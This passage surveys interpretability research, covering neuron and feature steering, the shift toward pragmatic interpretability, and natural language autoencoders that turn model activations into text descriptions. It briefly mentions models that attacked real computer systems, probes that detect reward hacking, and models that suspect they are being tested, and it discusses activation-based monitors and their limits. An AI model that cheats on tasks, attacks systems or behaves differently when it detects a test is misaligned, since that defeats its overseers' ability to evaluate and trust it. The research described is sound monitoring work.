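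Learned features can mislead in a similar way. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, compares two features for "green" that can both be active on the same prompt even though only one affects the answer. A language model's predictions of which features would work for steering improved modestly when they took into account the later features that each one influences. There is a similar case for examining a neuron's output as well as its inputs.

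It is also possible to control a behaviour without explaining it. *Neuron Persona Library* changed Qwen3-8B's account of itself by pushing single neurons far beyond their usual activity. In a repeat of 580 of the clearest cases with the prompts batched differently, 536 gave the same result. The effect is therefore fairly repeatable, but it doesn't explain the model's usual answer and may differ on other prompts.

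A good explanation can also offer little control over behaviour. Shone and Dunlap could interpret most of the neurons involved in recalling a fact, but changing one of them rarely changed the answer. By contrast, the "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found is both interpretable and effective when changed on its own.

### From complete mechanisms to text descriptions

These practical results have influenced what large interpretability teams work on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that a Google DeepMind team was moving from reverse-engineering whole models to problems on which it could measure progress. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

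Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

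Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the old goal's difficulty. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, for instance when they attacked real computer systems.

Lindsey reports more progress in translating internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding:

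share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean vector)

The share rose from about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries of text to 0.6–0.8. This is a population-level method because it uses the whole activation vector without singling out individual neurons.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description already mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit references to ones about a mouse, turned both descriptions back into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. This succeeded about half the time, which suggests that the description captured only part of a plan.

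The descriptions also contain false details. One might name a king who never appears in the passage about a dynasty that it describes. The training doesn't require each statement to be true, and the wrong king may still help to rebuild the vector if he conveys the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

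Lindsey writes that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fitted directions are also still used for monitoring. Goodfire argues for reading individual neurons, but its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

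Text descriptions are hardest to check when they concern something a model never writes, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the descriptions with, so they tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic.
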